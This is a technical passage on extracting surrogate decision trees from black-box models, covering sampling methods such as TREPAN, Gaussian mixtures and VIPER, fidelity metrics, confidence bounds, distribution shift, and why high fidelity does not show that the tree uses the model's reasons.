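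C4.5 and TREPAN also differ in their target, number of cases and kind of test, so Craven removed parts of TREPAN one at a time, on six data sets, and measured fidelity on real test cases. Without m-of-n tests, trees with the same number of nodes were less faithful on most problems. On the promoter data, a single m-of-n test did better than much larger trees made of simple tests. Growing the tree best-first rather than a whole level at a time made almost no difference to fidelity, although it lets the user stop at any size.

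Removing the generated queries, so that TREPAN had only the relabelled training rows, clearly lowered fidelity on three of the six problems: heart disease, promoters and word stress. It had little effect on voting or on protein coding, where the training sets were very large. On the last problem, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, removing the queries raised fidelity from 89.3% to over 95%.

Craven's explanation is that TREPAN draws each feature independently, although many features in the telephone data depend on each other. Of the 1,000 borrowers in the previous section, 40% have a new account and 40% have paid late; 30% have both, and 10% have a new account but no late payment. If the two features were drawn independently, 16% of the generated applicants would have both, and 24% would have a new account but no late payment. A tree fitted to such queries uses its few splits on people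 who are rare or could not exist.

To correct for this, the thesis version of TREPAN re-estimates the marginals at a node from the training rows that reach it. After a split on late payment, for instance, the new estimates would reflect that 75% of late payers have new accounts. Re-estimating made almost no difference in Craven's tests. Drawing every possible value equally often, without using the training data, was considerably worse, especially on the telephone problem.

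### Born-again trees and the shortage of deep samples

One way to respect the dependencies is *rejection sampling*, which draws whole inputs from a realistic distribution and discards those that fail the tests on the path. According to *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), Breiman and Shang used this method to generate the extra data for their born-again trees. It works with any distribution that a program can draw from, and it works well near the root.

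The share of draws that reach a node shrinks with each split above it. If one input in a thousand reaches a node, 20,000 draws leave 20 usable cases there, and getting 1,000 would take a million draws. So the born-again method also runs short of cases deep in the tree, though a few levels further down than the baseline.

Bastani and colleagues avoid this by choosing a distribution that a program can restrict to any node directly. They fit a *Gaussian mixture* to the training inputs, which describes the population as K overlapping groups. Group j has a weight φ_j, which is its share of the population, and a mean μ_ji and standard deviation σ_ji for each feature i. The features are independent within each group but not across the whole population, because groups with high incomes can also have, say, high ages.

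The tests on the path to a node confine each feature i to a range from s_i to t_i (either end may be infinite). The share of group j in the population that reaches the node is then proportional to

$$\phi_j \prod_i p_{ji},$$

where p_ji is the probability that a normal variable with mean μ_ji and standard deviation σ_ji falls between s_i and t_i. The algorithm picks a group with these adjusted probabilities and then draws each feature from that group's bell curve, cut off at s_i and t_i. Every draw lands in the node, however deep it is.

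Suppose 70% of applicants belong to a younger group with a mean income of 30 thousand and a standard deviation of 8 thousand, and the other 30% belong to an older group with a mean of 60 thousand and a standard deviation of 10 thousand. At a node for incomes above 50 thousand, the formula gives the younger group a share of 1.7% and the older group 98.3%. The applicants generated there will mostly be older, as they should be, even though no test on the path uses age.

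With these samples the algorithm chooses the split, on feature i at threshold t, that has the largest *gain*:

$$G(i,t) = H_{\text{node}} - H_{\text{left}} - H_{\text{right}}.$$

Each H is the Gini impurity of the black box's outputs within a group of inputs, multiplied by the group's share of all inputs. The three groups are the inputs that reach the node, those among them with x_i at or below t, and those with x_i above t. For the black box that predicts default for the 400 late payers among 1,000 borrowers, H at the root is 0.48. A split on late payment reduces it to zero, a gain of 0.48, while a split on new account gains only 0.16. Weighting by group size, which has the same role as reach in TREPAN, makes gains at different leaves comparable, and the algorithm always expands the leaf with the largest gain.

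Bastani and colleagues found that their trees had higher fidelity than CART trees on all twelve combinations of data set and black box they tested. Some of the results are below. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed positives and false positives, judged here against the black box's answers.

| Data set | Black box | Measure of fidelity | Bastani and colleagues | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
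| Breast cancer | random forest | F1 (higher is better) | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Prostate cancer | random forest | F1 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | neural network | F1 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Student grades | random forest | mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Pendulum | control policy | mean squared error | 0.56 | 1.66 |
| Mountain car | control policy | agreement | 81.3% | 78.6% |

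Many of the differences are small. The smallest, 0.970 against 0.967 for a forest on skin-disease data, could easily be chance, but all twelve are unlikely to favour one method by luck. The large gap for the prostate forest comes from a data set of 97 patients, and extra queries should help most when data are scarce. In a separate test, on a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features, that method's trees were more faithful than both CART and born-again trees at every size. The forest was a poor predictor, with an F1 of 0.24 against the true labels.

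### What the convergence theorem promises

Bastani and colleagues also proved that their tree settles down as the number of queries grows. They define the *exact greedy tree* T\* as the tree that the same procedure would build with infinitely many samples at each node. For any small ε and δ, there is a number n of samples per node such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the extracted tree T satisfies

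$$\Pr_{x \sim P}[T(x) = T^*(x)] \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

The proof assumes that P has a bounded, continuous density on a bounded region and that no two splits tie for the largest gain.

The theorem does not say that T converges to the black box. Suppose a lender's model refuses requests for less than 20 thousand or more than 75 thousand, requests are spread evenly between 0 and 100 thousand, and the analyst allows the tree one split. The greedy choice is to split at 75 thousand, predicting refusal above and acceptance below. As the number of queries grows, the threshold in T approaches 75 thousand, but fidelity never exceeds 80% because the tree gets every request below 20 thousand wrong. A second split would fix this case. But if a black box refuses whenever debt exceeds income, its boundary is slanted, and a tree of one-feature tests can only approximate it with a staircase, so any limit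 on the tree's size leaves some disagreement.

T\* also depends on P, which here is the fitted mixture. If the mixture describes real applicants poorly, even unlimited queries will produce a tree for the wrong population.

Nor does the theorem give a value for n. Zhou and Hooker (2016), in *Interpreting Models via Single Tree Approximation*, let the data decide it separately at each node. They compare the best split so far with its rivals and estimate the probability p that a fresh batch of queries would reverse the order. If p is above the level α that the analyst accepts, they raise the number of queries from n to

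$$n' = n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z_p}\right)^2$$

and test again. With p = 0.2 after 1,000 queries and α = 0.05, the next target is about 3,800. Two nearly equal splits could call for an enormous number, so the procedure has a ceiling, at which it takes whichever split is ahead. The work grew out of a screening tool for depression, in which a tree that imitated a random forest cut a questionnaire from 82 questions to an average of seven.

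An analyst can also fix the number of queries in advance. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) limits the search to a finite set of candidate trees and computes how many queries are enough to estimate every candidate's agreement with the model to within a chosen tolerance. By one standard bound, ln(2M/δ)/(2ε²) queries are enough for M trees, where ε is the tolerance and 1 − δ is the confidence level. For a billion trees, a tolerance of two percentage points and 95% confidence, that is about 30,500 queries, which is practical for most models. Its method then searches for the trees with the best trade-offs between agreement and a score for ease of explanation.

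Greedy growth is a separate limitation that more queries do not remove. Some solvers instead search for the best tree of a given size. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that these solvers could produce surrogates if the target column were replaced with the model's outputs, with no other change.

### Choosing the queries

More samples help only if they resemble real inputs. A fitted density such as the Gaussian mixture captures broad dependencies between features but only approximates exact ones. If the monthly payment always equals the loan divided by the number of months, a mixture will generate many applicants who violate that rule. Bastani and colleagues list more expressive input distributions as future work.

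Real inputs without labels avoid the problem because they come from the world and so have the right dependencies. Craven recommends them where they are plentiful, as with uncharacterised DNA sequences or a robot's sensor readings. Their number is fixed, though, so a deep tree will exhaust them too. They also provide little information about combinations that have yet to occur, which matters if the analyst wants to know how f would treat an unusual applicant.

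As a compromise, Zhou and Hooker's method takes the real rows that reach each node, adds random noise to them, and keeps the results that still satisfy the path to that node. The generated inputs stay close to real ones, but if only five real rows reach a node, a thousand queries there form five small clusters, and the tree learns nothing about the space between them. *GEAR* (2026), which distills large models of tabular data into smaller ones that are not readable trees, uses generated rows only to query the large model, then anchors the small model on real data.

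Sometimes the analyst has no data, for example when the training records are confidential. In *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) measured how much this harms the extracted trees. They trained networks on eight data sets, mostly from banking and medicine, fitted trees to the networks' outputs for 10,000 made-up queries, and scored the trees on real test rows.

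| Source of the tree | Mean fidelity on real rows |
|---|---|
| Queries from a standard normal distribution | 59.7% |
| Queries from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 | 72.8% |
| Queries from a random mix of distributions | 73.2% |
| Network's weights, with no queries (I-Net) | 86.2% |

Using more than 10,000 queries did not raise fidelity, so the problem was the distribution the queries were drawn from. On one set of breast-cancer data, trees built from uniform and normal queries agreed with the network on only 39% and 32% of real cases, respectively, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

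One tree extracted from a network that predicts credit-card default matched the network on 82.7% of the generated queries but on only 25.3% of the real clients. The tree first tested whether a past payment was above 373,000, which was true of only 6 of the 30,000 real clients. Nearly all the others ended up in a single leaf, which predicted default. This tree was unusually bad, since the same way of generating queries averaged 69.2% agreement on these data over ten attempts. But an analyst with no real rows cannot tell a bad attempt from a good one, because the only fidelity score available is measured on the generated queries.

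The I-Net, in the last row of the table, is a network that takes another network's weights as input and returns a tree. To train it, Marton and colleagues generate many artificial data sets and train a network on each. The I-Net needs the weights of the model under study, so someone who can only query the model cannot use it. It also did not always achieve higher fidelity than querying. On heart disease, its tree had a fidelity of 73.3%, against 85.7% for uniform queries.

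### Extraction in 2025 and 2026

Much current work is simpler than TREPAN, which is now three decades old. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) explains a model that classifies the nodes of a graph, and its last step is the baseline method of fitting one shallow tree to the model's predictions. The tree's input columns come from explanations of predictions rather than from raw features. Each column records whether a node at a certain distance contributed a certain feature to the explanation, so the tree can only be as informative as those explanations. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for asking logical questions about a tree, accepts surrogates from a standard learner or from generated data. It attaches a fidelity to each leaf, so a reader can see which rules to trust less.

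Query-based extraction is most developed for *control policies*, models that choose an action in each state of a changing situation, such as which way to push a cart to keep a pole upright. If the surrogate is going to act in place of the policy, its actions determine which states come next, so a small error can lead to a state that the original policy would never have reached and that is missing from the surrogate's training data.

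*SPOT* (2025) describes the standard remedy, an older algorithm called DAgger. It runs the current imitator, collects the states that it reaches, asks the original policy what it would have done in them, and refits on the enlarged data. VIPER, published in 2018, applies this to trees and concentrates on the states where a mistake is costly. It weights each state s by

$$\ell(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

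where V(s) is the reward that the original policy can expect from s onwards and Q(s,a) is the expected reward if it first takes action a. The difference is the cost of the worst possible action. When the pole is upright, a wrong push costs little, but when it is about to fall, a wrong push loses the game.

*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) still used VIPER and CART as its tree baselines. The policy in that study did not supply Q, so the researchers substituted the gap between the policy's scores for its two best actions. *Active Feature Acquisition for Cost-Efficient Temporal Prediction with Reduced Participant Burden* (2026) extracts trees from a policy that decides which measurements to request from study participants. It produces one shallow tree for each measurement period, so staff can follow the policy by hand or write it into the study protocol.

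Other recent work changes what each query returns. *Smoothing the Black-Box* (2026) gives the imitator an estimate of how far each generated input lies from the black box's decision boundary, and on which side, instead of only a class. This helped most when the number of generated points was small or moderate. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) studies how to copy a model when each query also returns a similar input that would get a different answer. It finds that a tree-based model is easier to imitate with another tree, because both have boundaries parallel to the axes.

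A language model can also choose the queries. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, a language model wrote and ran short programs to probe 32 clinical predictors, then proposed a formula, rather than a tree, as a surrogate for each. A run took a median of 16 minutes and 12 calls to the query tool. Measured by R², the language model's surrogate was closer to the predictor than a human analyst's in 28 of the 32 cases. It did worst on neural networks, although the researchers had expected tree-based predictors to be the hardest to describe.

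## What does a fidelity score measure?

The extraction studies reported fidelity using several metrics, including the percentage of matching classes, F1, mean squared error and R². *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) proposes a framework for language models in which such scores measure agreement on predictions, while agreement on attributions and on mechanisms is treated separately. Even for predictions, the score depends on the metric and the test inputs, and an unlucky choice of either can make a useless tree look excellent.

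### Comparing classes

For n test inputs, the simplest score is the share on which the two classes match:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[T(x_i) = f(x_i)],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the classes match and 0 if they don't. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, use this formula for surrogate trees with three levels. Agreement gives every input the same weight, so a tree can score well by getting the common class right.

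Suppose f classifies 120 of 1,000 applicants as high risk. Tree A has no tests and predicts low risk for everyone. Tree B classifies 100 applicants as high risk, including 80 of the 120 that f does. Tree A matches f on 88% of applicants and tree B on 94%, so the two trees appear similarly faithful to f.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that two models would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

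Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect if each model made high-risk predictions at random, at its actual overall rate. For tree A, p_e is also 0.88, so kappa is 0. For tree B, p_e is 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.804, so kappa is 0.136/0.196 = 0.69.

F1 removes the easy majority in another way. It takes one class as "positive" and treats the black box's classes as the right answers:

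$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

TP is the number of inputs that both the tree and the black box classify as positive, FP is the number that only the tree classifies as positive, and FN is the number that only the black box classifies as positive. The score leaves out inputs that both classify as negative, so a large number of them cannot raise it.

| Score | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
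| Agreement | 88% | 94% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.69 |
| F1, high risk as positive | 0 | 0.73 |
| F1, low risk as positive | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The last row shows that F1 helps only if the rarer class is the positive one.

Black boxes often predict one class for most cases. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained eight black boxes on data about income, bar exams, intensive care and reoffending. Each predicted its more common class for 62% to 96% of test cases, so a tree that always predicted that class could have reached 96% agreement with one of them. When they kept only the bar-exam features that carried no information about race, every black box and every surrogate predicted a single class. Fidelity was then the same for every racial group, but the explanations were trivial.

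Two models can also agree because both are good at the same task. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) point out that two independently trained models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of cases, because they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, which is at most 25% + 5% of the time. To separate this from real imitation, they train a second large model independently, distill it in the same way, and check how well the distilled model matches the first large model. An analyst could do the same with trees. If a tree extracted from another black box matches f almost as well as T does, T's score mostly reflects what any competent model would predict. A label tree is an easier baseline to build, and it matched the black box on 90% of the 1,000 borrowers in the earlier example.

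### Comparing scores and probabilities

Matching classes can hide large differences in scores. If f gives an applicant a 0.51 probability of default and T gives 0.99, both predict default and the agreement is perfect. If T gives 0.49 instead, the classes differ although the probabilities are almost equal. Mean squared error compares the numbers themselves:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f(x_i) - T(x_i)\big)^2.$$

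The first pair contributes 0.23 to the sum and the second 0.0004. Because gaps are squared, one gap of 0.5 adds as much as 25 gaps of 0.1. MSE is in squared units of the output, so an MSE of 400 could be tiny for house prices but is impossible for probabilities.

R² removes the units by comparing the errors with the spread of the black box's outputs. R Documentation gives the version that its surrogate-tree function reports:

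$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(f - T)}{\text{Var}(f)}.$$

The measure remains standard, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R² to score local surrogates. But a constant gap between T and f does not affect the variance of their differences. If T's probability is 0.2 below f's for every applicant, the differences do not vary, so this R² is 1.

The version of R² described earlier has the squared differences themselves in the numerator:

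$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f(x_i) - T(x_i))^2}{\sum_i (f(x_i) - \bar f)^2},$$

where f̄ is the mean of f's outputs. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, give this form for local surrogates, with extra weight on inputs near the case of interest. If f's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the tree with the constant gap of 0.2 scores 0 by this formula. The two versions coincide on the fitting rows of an ordinary regression tree, because each leaf value is the mean of f's outputs there and the differences average to zero. On a new population they can come apart, so a report should state which one it uses.

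R² also depends on how much f's scores vary. With a typical error of 0.1, R² is 0.75 when the standard deviation of f's scores is 0.2, but 0.31 when it is 0.12. A low R² in a subgroup may therefore mean that the surrogate makes larger errors there, or only that f gives everyone in the subgroup similar scores. Eshbaugh attributes the drop in R² among low-income areas to the network's nonlinear behaviour there, but a narrower spread of scores would also have lowered it.

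For regression, Munoz and colleagues divide each absolute gap between the model's output and the surrogate's by the larger of the two outputs, average the results and subtract the average from 1. The same gap therefore lowers the score more when the outputs are small. A gap between 0.01 and 0.02 gives a result of 0.5 before averaging, while a gap between 0.90 and 0.91 gives about 0.01.

When both models return a probability for each class k, an analyst can use the average *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which Stanton and colleagues report alongside agreement:

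$$\text{KL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_k f_k(x_i)\,\ln\frac{f_k(x_i)}{T_k(x_i)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0 when the model f and the tree T give identical probabilities, and it penalises false confidence heavily. If f gives one of two classes a probability of 0.51, the input contributes 1.57 when T gives that class 0.99, but only 0.0008 when T gives it 0.49. The divergence is infinite if T gives a probability of 0 to a class to which f gives a positive probability. This often happens with trees fitted to hard outputs, because any leaf with only one class gives the others a probability of 0. Fitting the tree to soft outputs usually avoids the problem.

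A catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists most of these scores and several others, including Pearson correlation. Correlation is unaffected by scale or constant gaps, so a tree whose outputs are always half of f's would get a perfect score.

The right measure depends on what the tree is for. *ShapShift* (2026) uses surrogate trees to explain why a model's average prediction differs between two populations. In one example, a neural network's average prediction was 0.083 higher in the second population. When outputs are 0 or 1, a tree that agrees with the model on 95% of each population can still misstate each average by up to 0.05, and the difference between them by up to 0.10, which is more than the whole shift. Ordinary tree-growing methods don't aim to match this difference, so *ShapShift* proposes a splitting criterion tied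 to the part of the shift the tree leaves unexplained.

### Small groups disappear in the average

If we divide the inputs into groups, agreement is an average weighted by group size:

$$\text{Fid}_P = \sum_g P(g)\,\text{Fid}_g.$$

Suppose 1% of a lender's applicants are over 80, and the tree gives a different class from the model for all of them but the same class for everyone else. The tree's fidelity is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 99%. The lender could truthfully report this figure even though the tree misdescribes every decision about applicants over 80.

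Balagopalan and colleagues measured how far the worst-served group falls below the average:

$$\Delta = \max_g\,(\text{Fid} - \text{Fid}_g).$$

For sparse trees fitted to a neural network's outputs, Δ was about one percentage point on three of the four data sets and 11.5 points on the bar-exam data, which recorded five racial groups. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest. Oversampling minority groups when fitting the tree did not reliably narrow the gaps, and in one case widened them.

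They also proved that a tree reproduces the black box's difference in average output between two groups, such as the refusal rate for women minus the refusal rate for men, only if the average error T − f is the same in both groups. Agreement ignores the sign of these errors. Suppose f refuses 30% of women and 20% of men, while T refuses 25% of each because it accepts some women whom f refuses and refuses some men whom f accepts. Agreement can be 95% in both groups, so Δ is 0, yet the black box has a ten-point disparity and the tree has none. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) focuses on the agreement-based version of Δ, which would not detect this difference. An auditor should also compare the two models' refusal rates within each group.

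Fidelity can also differ between predicted classes. Tree B matches f on 98% of the applicants that f classifies as low risk but on only 67% of those it classifies as high risk. The DFKI catalogue mentions per-class scores as a remedy for unbalanced data.

### How many test inputs are enough?

A score from a finite test is an estimate. If the tree agrees with f on a share p of n independently drawn inputs, the 95% interval is roughly

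$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If the tree agrees with the model on 95% of 1,000 inputs, the normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of ±1.4 percentage points. With 100 inputs, the interval is ±4.3 points, and the approximation is less reliable because there are only five disagreements.

The formula fails when there are no disagreements, because it gives an interval of zero width. In that case, we can find the highest true disagreement rate q that would still give no disagreements on n inputs with 5% probability. Solving (1 − q)^n = 0.05 gives q ≈ 3/n. A tree that matches f on all of 1,000 inputs could therefore disagree with it on about 0.3% of the population.

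The intervals are much wider for small groups. A random test set of 1,000 applicants contains about ten from a group that makes up 1% of the population, and if the tree matches f on all ten, its disagreement rate in that group could still be as high as 26%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 group members, all matching. A random sample would need about 30,000 applicants to include that many, but the analyst can also sample from the group directly, because a fidelity test needs no true labels.

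These intervals are valid only if the test inputs were not used to build or choose the tree. If an analyst fits 50 trees and reports the one with the best test score, part of that score is luck, and that tree needs another test on new inputs.

### A guarantee from the fitting sample

Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, obtain a guarantee without a separate test set. They distinguish fidelity on a finite set of examples from *probabilistic fidelity*, which is the probability that the tree and the black box agree on an input drawn from P:

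$$\text{Fid}_P(T,f) = \Pr_{x\sim P}[T(x) = f(x)].$$

An analyst measures the first but usually wants to know the second. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". Here it means that the probabilistic fidelity is at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

The basic argument concerns trees that match the queries by luck. If a tree disagrees with f on more than a share ε of inputs, the chance that it matches f on all of m random queries is less than (1 − ε)^m. The learner chooses from a large set of possible trees, and if there are |H| of them, the chance that any bad one survives is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m. This is below δ whenever

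$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}.$$

The black box can be any classifier, because the argument only counts bad trees.

A small tree rarely matches every query, so Ozaki and colleagues extend the bound to trees with up to k disagreements in the fitting sample. Their condition, which also requires m ≥ k/ε, is

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left[\ln\frac{|H|\,(k+1)\,\varepsilon^{1-k}}{\delta} + k\right] + k.$$

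This formula cannot hold in general. With ten possible trees, k = 0, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, it gives m = 0, which would guarantee 99% fidelity without any queries. The error comes from a step in the proof that treats 1 as no larger than ε. It has little effect on the study, because a direct binomial calculation using the study's own estimate of the number of trees confirms that all its sample sizes were large enough.

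The black boxes were four language models from the BERT and RoBERTa families. Each query was a sentence that gave a person's period of birth, birthplace and occupation, and the model had to fill in the missing pronoun, "she" or "he". Five periods, nine places and eight occupations make 360 possible sentences. Ozaki and colleagues set ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, and for trees with 3 to 18 tests and k from 0 to 15 they calculated sample sizes of 124 to 546 queries. Occupation mattered most in the extracted trees. The most frequent rule linked nurses to "she", followed by rules that linked industrialists, footballers and boxers to "he". This agreed with an earlier study of the same models.

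In every setting, the tree disagreed with the model on less than 20% of the fitting sample. But for k = 0, only the trees with 18 tests met the condition of no disagreements for all four models, so the guarantee did not cover every small tree. The guarantee is also weak, since it is only for 80% fidelity. If a model answered "she" for nurses and "he" for everyone else, a tree that always answered "he" would match it on 315 of the 360 sentences, or 87.5%.

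An analyst could query a black box this limited on all 360 sentences and compute the fidelity exactly, with fewer queries than the larger samples in the study. If there are too many inputs for that, testing the fitted tree on fresh queries still takes fewer queries than the PAC bound requires. Once the tree is fixed, 11 random queries without a disagreement are enough to support at least 80% fidelity with 90% confidence, because chance agreement has to be ruled out for only one tree instead of billions. The PAC bound is useful mainly when an analyst has to use every available query for fitting.

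### The same tree on different inputs

A score on the rows used to fit the tree is usually too high. A tree with no size limit can perfectly match a deterministic black box on any finite set of rows, so it can score 100% on the fitting rows and still agree poorly with the black box everywhere else. Held-out rows from the same source give a fairer score, but only for that source. For example, the credit-default tree from Marton and colleagues had high fidelity on generated clients and very low fidelity on real ones.

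Fidelity can also change when the mix of borrowers changes, even if both models stay the same. The label tree for the 1,000 borrowers disagrees with the black box only about the 10% who have a new account and no late payment. If an advertising campaign raised their share to 40%, agreement would fall from 90% to 60%.

Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani measured such changes on real data in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020). They trained a neural network and fitted explanations to it on one population, then scored the explanations on a second. These are the results for MUSE, which describes a black box with if-then rules.

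| Data | Agreement on the first population | Agreement on the second population |
|---|---|---|
| Bail outcomes, two US states | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| School records, two districts | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Health records, two counties | 0.79 | 0.61 |

The first column shows scores on the rows used for fitting, so the drop combines ordinary overfitting with the effect of changing the population. A score on held-out people from the first population would have separated the two.

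Lakkaraju and colleagues propose choosing the explanation by its worst agreement with the model over a range of small changes to the inputs, instead of its average agreement on the original inputs. On the bail data, a single rule set chosen this way scored 0.64 on the first state, well below MUSE, and 0.61 on the second, slightly above it. A collection of such rule sets, one for each cluster of defendants, did better on both states, with 0.82 and 0.77.

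A simplified model can closely match the original on familiar inputs but differ from it on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to predict closing brackets in nested sequences. They then simplified the models' attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier symbols to use. When they reduced the relevant internal vectors to four dimensions, a simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns that had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original still predicted almost perfectly, but the simplified model often differed from it.

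The size of the gap depended on the task. In models trained to complete Java code, simplifying one attention component produced a model that agreed with the original 75% of the time on repeated words in Java, and as little as 61% of the time in programming languages absent from the training data. On Java functions with deeper nesting than in training, there was no clear gap. These simplified models were edited copies of the originals. A surrogate tree is a separate model fitted to outputs, so there is even less reason to expect it to match f outside the inputs used to fit it.

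Later work shows that models can agree on familiar data yet disagree widely on other data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small models to judge whether brackets were balanced. In the training data, every sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, so a model could succeed by counting or by checking the nesting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar data, so any two agreed on at least 98% of it. One cluster of models accepted nearly all sequences with equal counts but bad nesting, while another rejected most of them. A third, smaller cluster judged sequences by the first symbol alone.

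If f were one of the models that check nesting, a surrogate that only counted brackets would score about 99% on familiar data and close to 0% on the new sequences. More test inputs from the familiar distribution would narrow the confidence interval around 99% but would not reveal this failure. To detect it, the analyst has to query f on inputs where plausible rules give different answers.

### What to report with the score

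Yao and colleagues define the goal as fidelity on a *use set*, the inputs for which someone will rely on the explanation. Their checklist for explanations fitted after training includes the data used, the type of surrogate and its settings, the faithfulness measures, the variation across random seeds, and the known failures. The example below shows how a lender might report tree B's fidelity score. The figures for the label tree and the age groups are invented.

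| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of matching classes; kappa is 0.69 |
| Inputs | 1,000 applicants from the latest quarter, all new to both models |
| Score | 94%, with a 95% interval of 92.5% to 95.5% |
| Baselines | 88% for always predicting low risk; 91% for a label tree |
| By the black box's class | High risk: 67% of 120 (58% to 75%); low risk: 98% of 880 (97% to 99%) |
| By age | Under 25: 84% of 200 (79% to 89%); 25 and over: 96.5% of 800 (95% to 98%) |
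| Share called high risk | Black box 12%; tree 10% |

The 94% fidelity score is correct, but the tree produces the opposite classification for one in three applicants that the black box classifies as high risk.

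## Does high fidelity show that the tree uses the same reasons as the model?

A fidelity score measures how closely the tree's outputs match the model's, but people usually read a surrogate tree to learn the model's reasons. If the tree splits on late payment, they conclude that the model refuses people for paying late. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) states this inference: if the tree approximates the model well enough, any issue in the model should also appear in the tree, so a user can debug the model by examining the tree.

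This is partly right, because the bound that fidelity sets on the difference in accuracy also applies to other shares of cases. With a fidelity of 98%, for example, the share of applicants who are both under 25 and refused differs by at most two percentage points between the two models. But the bound only covers averages over P. Whether f relies on a feature depends on what f would return if that feature had a different value, and the inputs needed to test this may hardly ever occur under P.

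### Two features that nearly always agree

Suppose a lender's model refuses exactly those applicants who have missed a payment (feature A). The lender's records also show whether an applicant has been charged a late fee (feature B). The two usually occur together, but the lender sometimes waives a fee or charges one by mistake.

| | Late fee | No late fee |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | 190 | 10 |
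| Missed none | 10 | 790 |

A surrogate whose only test is the late fee matches the model's output for 980 of these 1,000 applicants, a fidelity of 98%. Agreement is still high after correcting for the common class, with a kappa of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.95 for refusals. Yet the model uses missed payments and does not use the late fee at all.

Changing the inputs does expose it.

| Inputs | Agreement between T and f |
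|---|---|
| As recorded | 98% |
| A flipped, B unchanged | 2% |
| B flipped, A unchanged | 2% |
| Both flipped | 98% |

Flipping A while B stays the same reverses f's output for every applicant but leaves T's unchanged. The two then agree only on the 20 applicants they used to disagree about. In general, if A equals B for a share p of inputs, the fidelity is p and the agreement after the flip is 1 − p. So the more often A and B match, the higher the tree's fidelity and the less often it matches f's output after A flips.

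A learner with both columns and all 1,000 rows would split on A, because A separates the outputs perfectly. But a tree might split on B if the analyst's table lacks A. A split on B is also possible deep in the tree, where few rows are left. In a random sample of 50 applicants, there is a 36% chance that A and B match for every applicant, in which case the software breaks the tie arbitrarily. The tree might also use B if the model's real rule combines many columns in a way that a small tree cannot express but that B happens to summarise.

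The way the analyst generates queries also affects which feature the tree uses. TREPAN's original sampler draws each feature independently, which lowered fidelity on Craven's telephone data. In this example, though, independent draws would help because they break the link between A and B. A split on B then gains nothing, so the learner splits on A.

Even without new queries, an analyst can tell from the 20 disagreements which feature f uses, because f's output follows A in all of them. Dismissing this 2% as noise discards the only recorded cases that can distinguish the two features.

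### What-if questions and advice

According to the tree, the 190 applicants with both a missed payment and a fee are refused because of the fee. If one of them persuades the bank to refund it and applies again, the model still refuses, as it would for all 190. If the applicant instead avoids fees by paying on time until the old missed payment drops off the record, both features change and the model accepts. So advice taken from this tree works only if following it happens to remove the missed payment as well.

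In the United States, a creditor that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) quotes the official interpretation of the rule, which requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A notice that gave the late fee as a reason would name a factor the model never considered, however high the tree's fidelity. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the statute and the official interpretation still apply.

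A surrogate tree can conceal discrimination even when it matches the model's outputs. If the model uses an applicant's ethnicity, and nearly everyone in the applicant's neighbourhood shares that ethnicity, the tree may show only the neighbourhood. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) reports a study with legal experts, which found that explanations that matched a model's outputs could still mislead people about the features it used.

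### A feature missing from the tree may still matter

The late-fee tree omits the only feature its model uses. A more ordinary reason for omissions is that a small tree has room only for the splits that reduce its error most.

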